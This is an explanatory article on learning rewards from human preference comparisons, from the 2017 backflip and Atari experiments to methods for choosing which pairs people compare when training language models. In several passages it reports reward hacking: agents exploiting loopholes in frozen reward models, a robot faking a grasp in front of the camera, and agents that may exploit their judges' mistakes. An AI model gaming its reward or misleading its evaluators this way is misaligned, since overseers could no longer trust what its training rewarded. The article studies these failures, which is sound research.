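# Learning reward from human preference comparisons with gradient-based policy optimisation

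## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, using a number called the reward to measure how well it does. In many of its best-known successes, people could write the rule for the reward in advance, as with the score of a video game or a win at Go. Preference-based reinforcement learning is for tasks where nobody can write that rule. A person watches two attempts and picks the better one. The program either uses many such judgments to estimate the reward and trains on that estimate, or adjusts its behaviour directly from the judgments.

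Learning from preference comparisons is best known for its use in training chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat RLHF as the broader term because it also covers scores, corrections and written comments, but they acknowledge that usage varies.

### Why learn a reward at all

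In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. A formula for this would have to turn joint angles, heights and speeds into a number that is high for a good flip and low for everything else, including a backward fall that starts out looking like a flip. It is unclear how to write such a formula. Demonstrating the flip is also hard, because a person would have to work the joints of a body quite unlike a human one. But almost anyone who sees two short clips can tell which is closer to a backflip. After about 900 such judgments, collected in under an hour, the Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright.

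Even a reward that someone can write down often goes wrong. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no more dirt, so it can also get the reward by covering the dirt up. This is usually called reward hacking. The survey also describes three less well-known difficulties. A reward often has to guide the learner along the way as well as define the goal, and it is hard to balance the two. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, should count as infinitely bad, but the algorithms need finite numbers, so the designer has to pick one arbitrarily. When several aims compete, someone has to set the trade-off between them.

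With comparisons, the designer doesn't have to write these numbers, but a reward fitted to people's judgments still trades off, say, speed against safety at whatever rate those judgments happened to imply. Reward hacking also remains possible, and Kaufmann and colleagues note an ongoing debate over whether agents will learn to exploit the mistakes of the people who judge them.

The main alternative is to learn from demonstrations, either by copying them or by inferring the reward that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). Kaufmann and colleagues object that demonstrations do not reliably determine the reward behind them, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. They add that the approach requires a good demonstrator, whose performance is hard to surpass.

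Having a person supply the reward live would be too expensive, because modern systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, a person judges a small sample of behaviour, and a function fitted to those judgements, called the learned reward, supplies the reward the rest of the time. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

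### The vocabulary

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (for the Hopper, the positions and speeds of its joints) and returns an action (how hard to turn each joint).

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines it as a function from each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. Because actions are drawn from a distribution, the agent can act differently in the same situation on different attempts, and so try behaviour it has not produced before. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A small robot controller may have thousands of them, and a language model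 many billions. Training the policy means changing these parameters.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, observation and action by turns until the end. A segment is a short clip from a trajectory; the Hopper's judges saw clips of one to two seconds. Reward is the number that belongs to a single step, and return is the total over a trajectory. Since chance enters through the policy and often through the environment too, the return differs from one attempt to the next, and the aim of training is to raise its average, the expected return:

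$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(o_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\tau$ for a trajectory of $T$ steps, and $r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward at step $t$, given observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full weight, and with $\gamma = 1$ there is no discount.

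Gradient ascent increases a quantity like $J$ in small steps. For each parameter, the algorithm computes how fast $J$ would change if only that parameter increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and it points in the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. The algorithm moves all the parameters a short way in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce a quantity, such as a prediction error.

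Testing a billion parameters one at a time would take far too long. Backpropagation finds all the rates together. The computer runs the network forwards and keeps the intermediate results, then works back from the output to the input, applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer. This takes only a few times as much computation as the forward run, but it works only if the computer can calculate a slope for every operation along the way. Neural networks are designed to meet this condition, but a game console or a human judge doesn't meet it, so the gradient of expected return usually has to be estimated from sampled behaviour. This estimate is the policy gradient.

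### Four steps, and two departures from them

The standard method has two stages: learn a reward, then train a policy on it. In practice the work runs as a loop.

1. The agent acts. The current policy runs in the environment and produces a batch of trajectories.
2. A person compares. Pairs of segments from those trajectories go to a judge, who picks the better one or marks them as equal.
3. The reward model learns. This is a second neural network, which takes in behaviour and puts out a numerical score. Gradient descent adjusts its parameters until its scores predict the judge's choices, usually on the assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, that a larger difference in reward makes a preference more probable.
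4. The policy improves. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the expected return, with the reward model in place of the missing formula.

Then the agent acts again. The loop repeats because a better policy reaches situations that no one has yet judged, where the reward model's predictions are guesses. Christiano and colleagues ran the parts of the loop at the same time, so new comparisons kept arriving while the policy trained.

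Kaufmann and colleagues describe the practical advantages of splitting the process into two stages. Fitting the reward becomes an ordinary supervised-learning problem, so the existing tools for such problems can be used. Engineers can test the reward model before any policy depends on it. The agent can also keep training on behaviour that no person has looked at.

An alternative approach omits the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) describe some early versions that compare and rank whole policies, which requires many questions because the answers can't be reused. Direct methods were rare for a long time but came back with language models, mainly through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the policy by taking gradient steps on the preference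 data itself.

The other departure changes the fourth step. An evolution strategy (ES) adds random noise to the policy's parameters, scores the resulting variants, and moves the parameters towards the variants that scored well. It does not use gradients, so the policy does not have to be differentiable. The scores can come from a reward model, as before. Alternatively, people can compare the variants to decide which survive, without a reward model or gradients.

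### Why comparisons and not scores

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people compared clips consistently much more easily than they scored them, especially on the robot tasks. They chose comparisons even though a mark out of ten carries more information than a choice between two clips. In their experiment on the two kinds of label, a program replaced the human judge and supplied either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip, so the experiment didn't test how consistently people judge. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because true rewards there vary so widely in size that a network has trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

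Wirth and colleagues point out that a set of ratings always yields a ranking, but ratings cannot be derived from pairwise preferences alone. Ratings can therefore carry more information, though Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can convey this additional information reliably.

Researchers working on language models have also settled on comparisons. According to Lambert, the most common method is to have people rate two answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". At least one influential project that used an eight-point scale kept only which answer was preferred. Another reason he gives for relying on human judgment is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

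The price is that a comparison has no zero point. Both answers may be excellent, or both wrong, and the label looks the same.

### A language model as a policy

The same scheme applies to text with few changes from its use with robots. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It is therefore a policy in the sense above.

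| Term | Simulated robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Joint positions and speeds | The prompt, plus the response so far |
| Action | Forces at the joints | The next token |
| Trajectory | One full attempt | One full response |
| What people compare | Two short clips | Two responses to the same prompt |
| Reward | One number per step | Usually one number per response |
| Starting point | Random parameters | A model that already writes fluently |

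Lambert describes the same set-up more compactly, treating the whole response as a single action. The two descriptions agree if there is no discount and every token earns zero except the last, which earns the score of the whole response. He also stresses that the robot's action changes the situation it faces next, whereas in the standard language-model set-up the next prompt comes from a fixed collection, whatever the model has just written.

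The last row of the table matters because training that optimises the reward too hard can damage the abilities a language model already has. A robot policy that starts from random parameters has no such abilities to damage. Developers of language models therefore add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training.

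The loop also runs more slowly with text. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, on written examples, then fitted a reward model to comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. Later developers repeated the loop; Meta, for example, documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2.

### From 2011 to 2026

Researchers used human feedback in reinforcement learning before they used comparisons. In TAMER, a method from 2009, people scored an agent's actions as it went along. Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The early problems were small. Akrour's group worked on tasks with four degrees of freedom or a handful of discrete states, and modelled the reward as a weighted sum of hand-coded features. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues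 replaced the weighted sum with a deep network, which Abdelkareem and colleagues say no one had done before. This made it possible to work on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games. Researchers turned to language models in 2019, to summarising texts in 2020 and to following instructions with InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

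By 2026 RLHF is one part of post-training, the work that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Developers still use paid judges. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers who help improve its models. Many teams, however, rely on human judgments that others collected. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, ends with reinforcement learning on 75,815 prompts, with every reward coming from a publicly available reward model and no new human labels. *RRC* (2026) trains reward models on a public set of about 40,500 labelled preferences for open-ended chat, where no rule can check an answer.

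Developers may not need a learned reward when a rule can check the model's output. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the reinforcement-learning data for the language model Mellum 2 had an automatic test of correctness, so there was no need to train a reward model, whose noise might dominate the gradient. Handwriting has no such test, and Kuwata (2026), in *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*, tuned a Japanese handwriting generator on people's preferences instead.

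## A complete run: the 2017 Atari and robot experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments in 2017, on equipment that is now outdated. The robots' reward model was a network with two layers of 64 units, and an Atari run took about a day on one graphics card. But later work still starts from their design, which they also tested with parts removed.

The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, chose eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a reward, so they could measure how well the agent did. They hid this reward from the agent. Atari games show the score on the screen, so the team blacked out that area, and in the driving game Enduro they covered the speedometer too. The robot tasks normally end an attempt when the robot falls over, so the agent could learn that falling is bad before any person had said so. The team replaced these endings with a penalty that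 the agent had to learn like the rest of the reward. They also dropped the usual penalty for turning the joints too hard, because people can't see torque in a video.

### Three processes at once

Training the policy, judging clips and fitting the reward model ran in parallel as three processes, so policy training never paused while clips were being judged.

Clips lasted about 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. The team wanted the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their effort working out what they were looking at. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair, for a total of between 30 minutes and five hours of human work per task.

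The judge could answer left, right, tie or "can't tell". A tie was for clips that looked about equally good, and it counted as half a vote for each. "Can't tell" was for clips that the judge couldn't follow or evaluate, and the system discarded those pairs. Contractors were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and ignore how the agent had got there. Atari judges first played the game for five minutes. For the Hopper, contractors were to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right, and use its height as the tiebreaker. Such rules are close to a reward function in words, so judges on the standard tasks had less to decide than the phrase "human preferences" suggests.

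The reward model was an ensemble of three networks with the same design, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some comparisons appeared twice and others not at all. Networks trained this way tend to agree where they have plenty of data and differ where they have little, so their disagreement is a measure of uncertainty that takes little compute. The team put the three outputs on a common scale and averaged them to get the reward. To choose questions for the judge, the system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict the winner of each pair, and sent the judge the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

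The questions came thick and fast at first and then thinned out. On Atari the judge compared 500 pairs from an untrained policy, and after $T$ frames of training the rate of new questions was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6}.$$

The rate therefore halves by 5 million frames and falls to a tenth of its initial value by 45 million. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from the untrained policy. Many labels are collected early because the policy will learn the wrong behaviour if the reward model starts out poor, but some must be kept for situations that only a better policy reaches.

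### Why policy gradients

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a given action in a given situation is fixed. Here it could change during training, as new human comparisons updated the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which had already worked on problems with a shifting reward. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots. Nearly all the settings were standard, except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions varied. Without a suitable bonus, the policy might explore too little to adapt when the reward changed.

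The choice was sensible, but another method also worked. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, got comparable success with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns how valuable each action is and mostly takes the most valuable one. Their agent learned from stored experience, in which rewards could easily have become outdated as the reward model changed. To avoid this, it stored no rewards and scored each old step with the current reward model every time it reused that step.

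### Results on the robots

Each robot task used 700 human labels. For comparison, the team trained other agents on the true reward, and others on synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. With 700 labels, agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable. Human labels were typically somewhat less effective than synthetic ones, at worst about half as efficient. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels were clearly better, apparently because contractors had instructions to put standing upright first. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

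The agents did slightly better with 1,400 synthetic labels than with the true reward, which is odd because the labels contain no information that isn't already in that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gives credit to any behaviour that usually leads to reward, and so guides the agent earlier. An anonymous conference reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and wanted a more rigorous analysis. The conference version of the paper mentions two more mundane explanations, the scale of the rewards and the entropy bonus, but includes no experiment that distinguishes between the three.

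### Results on Atari

The Atari games were harder, and human raters made 5,500 comparisons for each. With synthetic labels, agents came close to the scores of agents trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons. They approached those scores more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never matched them in Space Invaders or Breakout, though they improved a good deal in both. Agents trained on human labels mostly did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels.

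Ibarz and colleagues later put approximate scores from synthetic labels beside their own, for the six games that both teams had used:

| Game | A2C, 5,500 labels (2017) | DQN, 6,800 labels (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. The agent failed at this game only when it was trained on people's answers. It never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are confusing to watch. Three of the researchers, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), wrote in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout.

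On Enduro, the agent trained on the contractors' answers beat the one trained on the game's score. Points come from overtaking, and an agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so A2C struggled even with the true reward. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. This seems mainly to have made up for A2C's poor exploration, since DQN does about as well from the ordinary score, and the table shows it reaching 1,600 from synthetic labels.

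Such help can also backfire. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball in Pong and Breakout than about scoring, so the agents sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The contractors also mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did little damage in most games.

### The backflip, and what it cost

Reaching a known reward was only a test. The method is meant for tasks like the Hopper's backflip, where the 900 answers took less than an hour while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes an attempt to write the reward by hand, which took two hours and produced this formula:

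$$r = b \, (1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

Here $b$ measures backward rotation, $h$ height, $v$ how hard the joints push in the direction they are already moving, and $s$ backward sliding. So a formula for a backflip exists, and the robot trained on it flipped, though less elegantly than the one trained on human preferences. The people who built the preference-based method judged this single comparison by eye, but the saving in time is plausible.

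The team taught two other new behaviours. The Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers. With about 1,300 answers, an agent in Enduro learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels, which took five hours, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because computing already cost nearly as much as labelling, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

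### Taking the design apart

To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time and trained on synthetic labels, averaging five runs per robot task and three per game. On some tasks, random questions worked better than questions chosen by ensemble disagreement. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble after finding that its choices were no better than random ones and that it slowed the reward model down. The 2017 test of a single network doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble, because without an ensemble there was no disagreement to measure, so the questions also had to be chosen at random.

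Using clips instead of single frames mattered more. Robot agents that learned from comparisons of single frames needed many more comparisons to reach the same level of performance. A longer clip gave the reward model more information per comparison, but less per frame. As described earlier, comparisons worked better than exact scores on the robot tasks, but neither worked better on Atari.

One failure came from collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, where each player tries to get the ball past the other's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win them. It returned every ball, and the rally repeated the same movements endlessly. This behaviour received a high learned reward even though neither player scored.

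Leike and colleagues attribute the failure to what happens after the feedback stops. The agent keeps exploring and reaches situations that no judge has seen, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Some of its predictions are too high, and training pushes the agent towards the situations that produce them. The endless rallies also fit what the early clips must have contained. A beginner at Pong misses the ball constantly and almost never scores, so the clips would have given plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that scoring is good. Had the questions continued, a judge would sooner or later have compared an endless rally with a clip of a point being won, and preferred the second.

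Better labels at the start might not have solved the problem. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from their most successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game than learning the reward and the policy together, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward climbed while their game scores collapsed. The researchers saw persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

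Continued feedback helps only if the human judge can see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to estimate.

### Limits of the evidence

Each 2017 result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. This is a serious weakness because chance has a large effect on results in deep reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the Half-Cheetah with TRPO ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p =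 0.0016). Christiano and colleagues used the same algorithm, and the Half-Cheetah was one of their robots. Their single runs are therefore weak evidence that human labels were half as efficient on any one task, and the pattern across fifteen tasks is better evidence.

Matthew Rahtz ran into the same instability when he rebuilt the system as a side project. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), he reports that the project took eight months instead of the planned three and cost about $850 in computing. Settings he had thought were fine for his simplest task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, worked in one run out of three. He did train an agent that beat the computer opponent at Pong every time.

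The researchers did some of the judging themselves. They labelled the Reacher and Half-Cheetah tasks for lack of time, and they also labelled all three new behaviours, including the backflip. People who know how the algorithm learns may give it more useful answers than a stranger would. Some researchers still label their own experiments. For *LEMUR* (2026), which trains a simulated cheetah for two judges with conflicting wishes, the researchers supplied the human labels, 200 from each judge. By contrast, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test on seven robot datasets, four of them labelled by people with no background in robotics. The average score over five seeds was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic ones. The gap is small, but these policies learned from recorded data rather than in a live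 loop like the one used in 2017.

Finally, all the reported results came from simulators, where 70 hours of practice is easy to provide. Most of the standard robot tasks also had one obvious aim, such as moving right as fast as possible. Household jobs can have several competing aims, as Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found with a real robot arm in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. When the arm had to put toast on a plate, one attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and another might use the spatula but drop the toast. People gave noisy answers when asked which attempt was better overall. The researchers let them judge speed, care, hygiene and other qualities separately, and the resulting policies beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points across four physical tasks.

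## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A person can judge only a small sample of what an agent does, so the people running the training have to decide what the judge compares, which pairs to show, when to ask, and who should judge.

### What to compare

The smallest comparison is between two actions, such as a robot bending its knee now or keeping it straight. Abdelkareem and colleagues point out that this is hard for the expert, who has to know where each action leads in the long run. Whole trajectories are easier to judge because the expert can see how each attempt turned out, but the algorithm then has to work out which of the many steps made the difference.

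Segments are a compromise between the two. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that longer segments worked better than single steps in *PEBBLE*, their training method for simulated robots, which agrees with the 2017 experiments. The two segments in a comparison should be equally long, because otherwise one could be preferred only for having more time to collect reward.

With language models, people compare whole responses, and the number of possible pairs rises from one with two responses to 45 with ten. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, note that developers commonly generate a few responses per prompt and label either one pair or every pair. Since generating a response costs much less than getting a human label, they propose generating many responses and labelling only the most informative pairs.

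### Random draw, disagreement and entropy

The simplest rule is to draw pairs at random. This takes almost no computation, but the reward model may already predict many of the answers correctly.

Two common alternatives pick out, from a large random batch, the pairs on which the reward model is least sure. One is the 2017 team's rule, disagreement, which uses the variance between several networks' predictions. The other is entropy, which needs only one network. If that network gives the left clip a chance $p$ of winning, the entropy in bits is

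$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certain winner. Suppose three networks predict the chance that the judge will prefer the left clip in each of three pairs:

| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Variance | Entropy of network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.107 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 |

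The networks disagree about pair A, so either answer will count against at least one of them. They agree about pair C, and the judge will probably give the answer they predict. They also agree about pair B, but they predict that it could go either way. If the two clips really are equally good, asking again will only produce more random choices. Disagreement sampling skips pair B, whereas entropy sampling ranks it level with pair A. Entropy also depends on which network makes the prediction. Network 1 alone would give pair A a score of only 0.47.

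Choosing pairs by disagreement misses errors that the networks share. If all three networks are wrong about pair C in the same way, their variance is zero and nobody asks for the comparison that would correct them. This may be one reason why choosing pairs at random worked better than choosing by disagreement on some tasks in the 2017 experiments.

### Before the first question

A robot with random parameters mostly twitches and falls over. A judge comparing two clips of this has little reason to prefer either one, so the answer gives little information about the task.

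PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore before anyone judges it. During this phase the agent has no task. It earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s$ is the current state, and $s^{k}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among a set of states the agent has visited. The reward is high when $s$ is far from $s^{k}$, so the agent learns to try many different postures and movements. By the time the questions start, one clip might show the robot rolling over and another might show it lurching forward, and a person who wants it to walk can rank the two.

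Ibarz and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by starting from human demonstrations, which require someone who can do the task. PEBBLE starts with exploration instead, which needs only computing time. It then keeps the experience it gathers and rescores it whenever the reward model changes.

### Simulated judges with human faults

Comparing methods fairly takes hundreds of training runs, too many for human judges. Researchers had usually relied on synthetic labels instead, but no person is as reliable as the program that supplies them. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, kept the program and gave it human faults. In the general form, the program prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$ with probability

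$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^i_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^i_t\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^j_t\right)}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a clip and $r^i_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $i$. A high $\beta$ makes the program consistent, and $\beta = 0$ makes it choose at random. If $\gamma$ is below 1, later steps count for more. The benchmark changes one thing at a time:

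| Simulated judge | What it does |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses by the formula with $\beta = 1$, so close calls are often wrong |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Discards a pair if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Tie-marking | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so the first step of a 50-step clip has 0.6% of the weight of the last |

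Lee and colleagues tested two walking robots and two tasks for a robot arm, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. They scored the arm by its success rate. For the walkers, they divided the agent's true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two earned the same return. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the middle half of the results.

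The benchmark compares PEBBLE with PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method. Both used the exploration phase and disagreement sampling. PEBBLE did better in most environments, especially with the robot arm. Faulty judges mainly lowered the scores, and Lee and colleagues describe no reversal of this order. Both methods worked fairly well when judges skipped pairs or marked ties, but often did badly when judges gave wrong answers. A method's score with a perfect judge is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work with people.

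On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, judges who skipped pairs or marked ties were more useful than the oracle. This is probably because the oracle has to name a winner even when two clips are almost identical, so the reward model treats a trivial difference as meaningful.

The best evidence for choosing questions by uncertainty comes from the same robot. Choosing by disagreement or entropy worked better than choosing at random, even though both led to more ties. A third rule, which spread the questions over as many different kinds of clip as possible, was no better than random and took longer to run. But the advantage of choosing by uncertainty may not extend to easier tasks. In the earlier experiments with *PEBBLE*, it helped on the four-legged robot and made no difference on the two-legged Walker or the Cheetah.

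The timing of the questions mattered less. Lee and colleagues asked the same total number of questions at a constant, falling or rising rate, and found that varying the rate brought no big gain in most environments. The 2017 team had asked many of its questions early, but it had no exploration phase to make the first clips worth judging.

### When all the clips look alike

Exploration makes the first clips varied, but as the policy improves on the current reward model, it may settle into one way of behaving. The clips in each pair then become hard to tell apart, and selecting which pairs to compare can't help much if all the candidates look the same.

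Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, train three policies instead of one. The first, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also get a bonus for being recognisable. A separate network, the discriminator, looks at a state and guesses which policy visited it, and policy $i$ receives

$$r_\phi(s,a) + \lambda \log q_\psi(i \mid s)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the learned reward, $q_\psi(i \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right policy, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. A policy receives the bonus only while its learned return is at least 90% of the anchor's, so it can't earn it by doing something distinctive and useless. The judge compares clips from different policies, and all three policies share one reward model. After each update to that model, the bonus stops for a while so that the policies can adapt.

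PB²'s advantage appeared mainly when the simulated judge was unreliable. With a perfect judge, it did about as well as QPA, a method that draws random pairs from a single policy's current behaviour. Driss and colleagues also tested a judge that answered at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other. With this judge, PB² reached a return of about 750 on the walking task, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE.

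Results are more mixed with very few comparisons. In a simple navigation task with four comparisons, PB² averaged −211 and QPA −406 (higher is better). With ten comparisons, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127. In a maze, PB² had the worst average of five methods after eight comparisons and the best after twenty. Each average comes from only five runs, and in some cases the runs vary widely.

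Driss and colleagues also tried training three policies, each with its own reward network, without a bonus for being different. The networks turned out much alike and the results were close to QPA's, so training three policies was not enough in itself. All of these tests used a simulated judge instead of people, so the claim that varied clips are easier for humans to judge is still an inference.

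Although PB² uses a population, it is not an evolutionary method. Each policy learns through soft actor-critic, an algorithm that follows gradients.

### Which responses to compare

Research on language models has produced conflicting advice about whether to ask for comparisons of near-ties. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking about them because they want a reward model that correctly predicts the winner of every pair. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated reward difference from its margin of error, and the pair with the highest result goes to the judge. Suppose the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so the judge compares the second. The first estimate has a wider margin of error, but its winner is already clear, while either response in the second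 pair could be better.

They also work out how many labels this can save. In their example, 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a reward difference of 1 and the last has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on the margin of error needs about 10,000 labels to settle every winner, while theirs needs about 200.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by experiment. They collected responses from 30 language models, chose one pair per prompt by various rules, and had another language model do the judging. They then used each set of labels twice, to fine-tune a model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows some of the gains over the starting model on standard tests:

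| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be among the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a small model against a large one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Fine-tuning on uncertain pairs gave worse results than fine-tuning on random ones, and the small advantage of uncertain pairs for the reward model was within the noise. Pairs with a large gap worked well for both. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one gives a less noisy training signal than a choice between two good ones. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. The last rule in the table used no judge and treated the larger model's response as the better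 one. It did best in fine-tuning with DPO but much worse with two other algorithms.

The different aims explain part of the conflict. Someone who needs to determine the winner of every pair in a fixed collection should prioritise labelling the close pairs, whereas a policy may learn more from pairs with an obvious winner. The aims can't explain all of it, because pairs with large gaps also produced the best reward model in the table.

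Careful selection may also bring no benefit. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, drawing new responses from the current policy throughout training. Their rule picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It helped with one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

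Both this rule and the successful one in *ActiveUltraFeedback* select pairs with large gaps, so the pool of responses may matter more than the rule. Thirty models of different sizes produce some very good and some very bad responses, while one policy answering the same prompt several times probably produces a much narrower range. Han and colleagues report consistent gains with responses from a single model, but they chose all their pairs before training began. Anyone who draws fresh responses during training should start with random pairs and adopt a more elaborate rule only if it does better.

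### Human judges and AI judges

The 10% error rate in B-Pref is realistic, since the contractors in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues made mistakes at up to that rate. Collecting more labels tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not errors that judges share, such as a preference for flattery.

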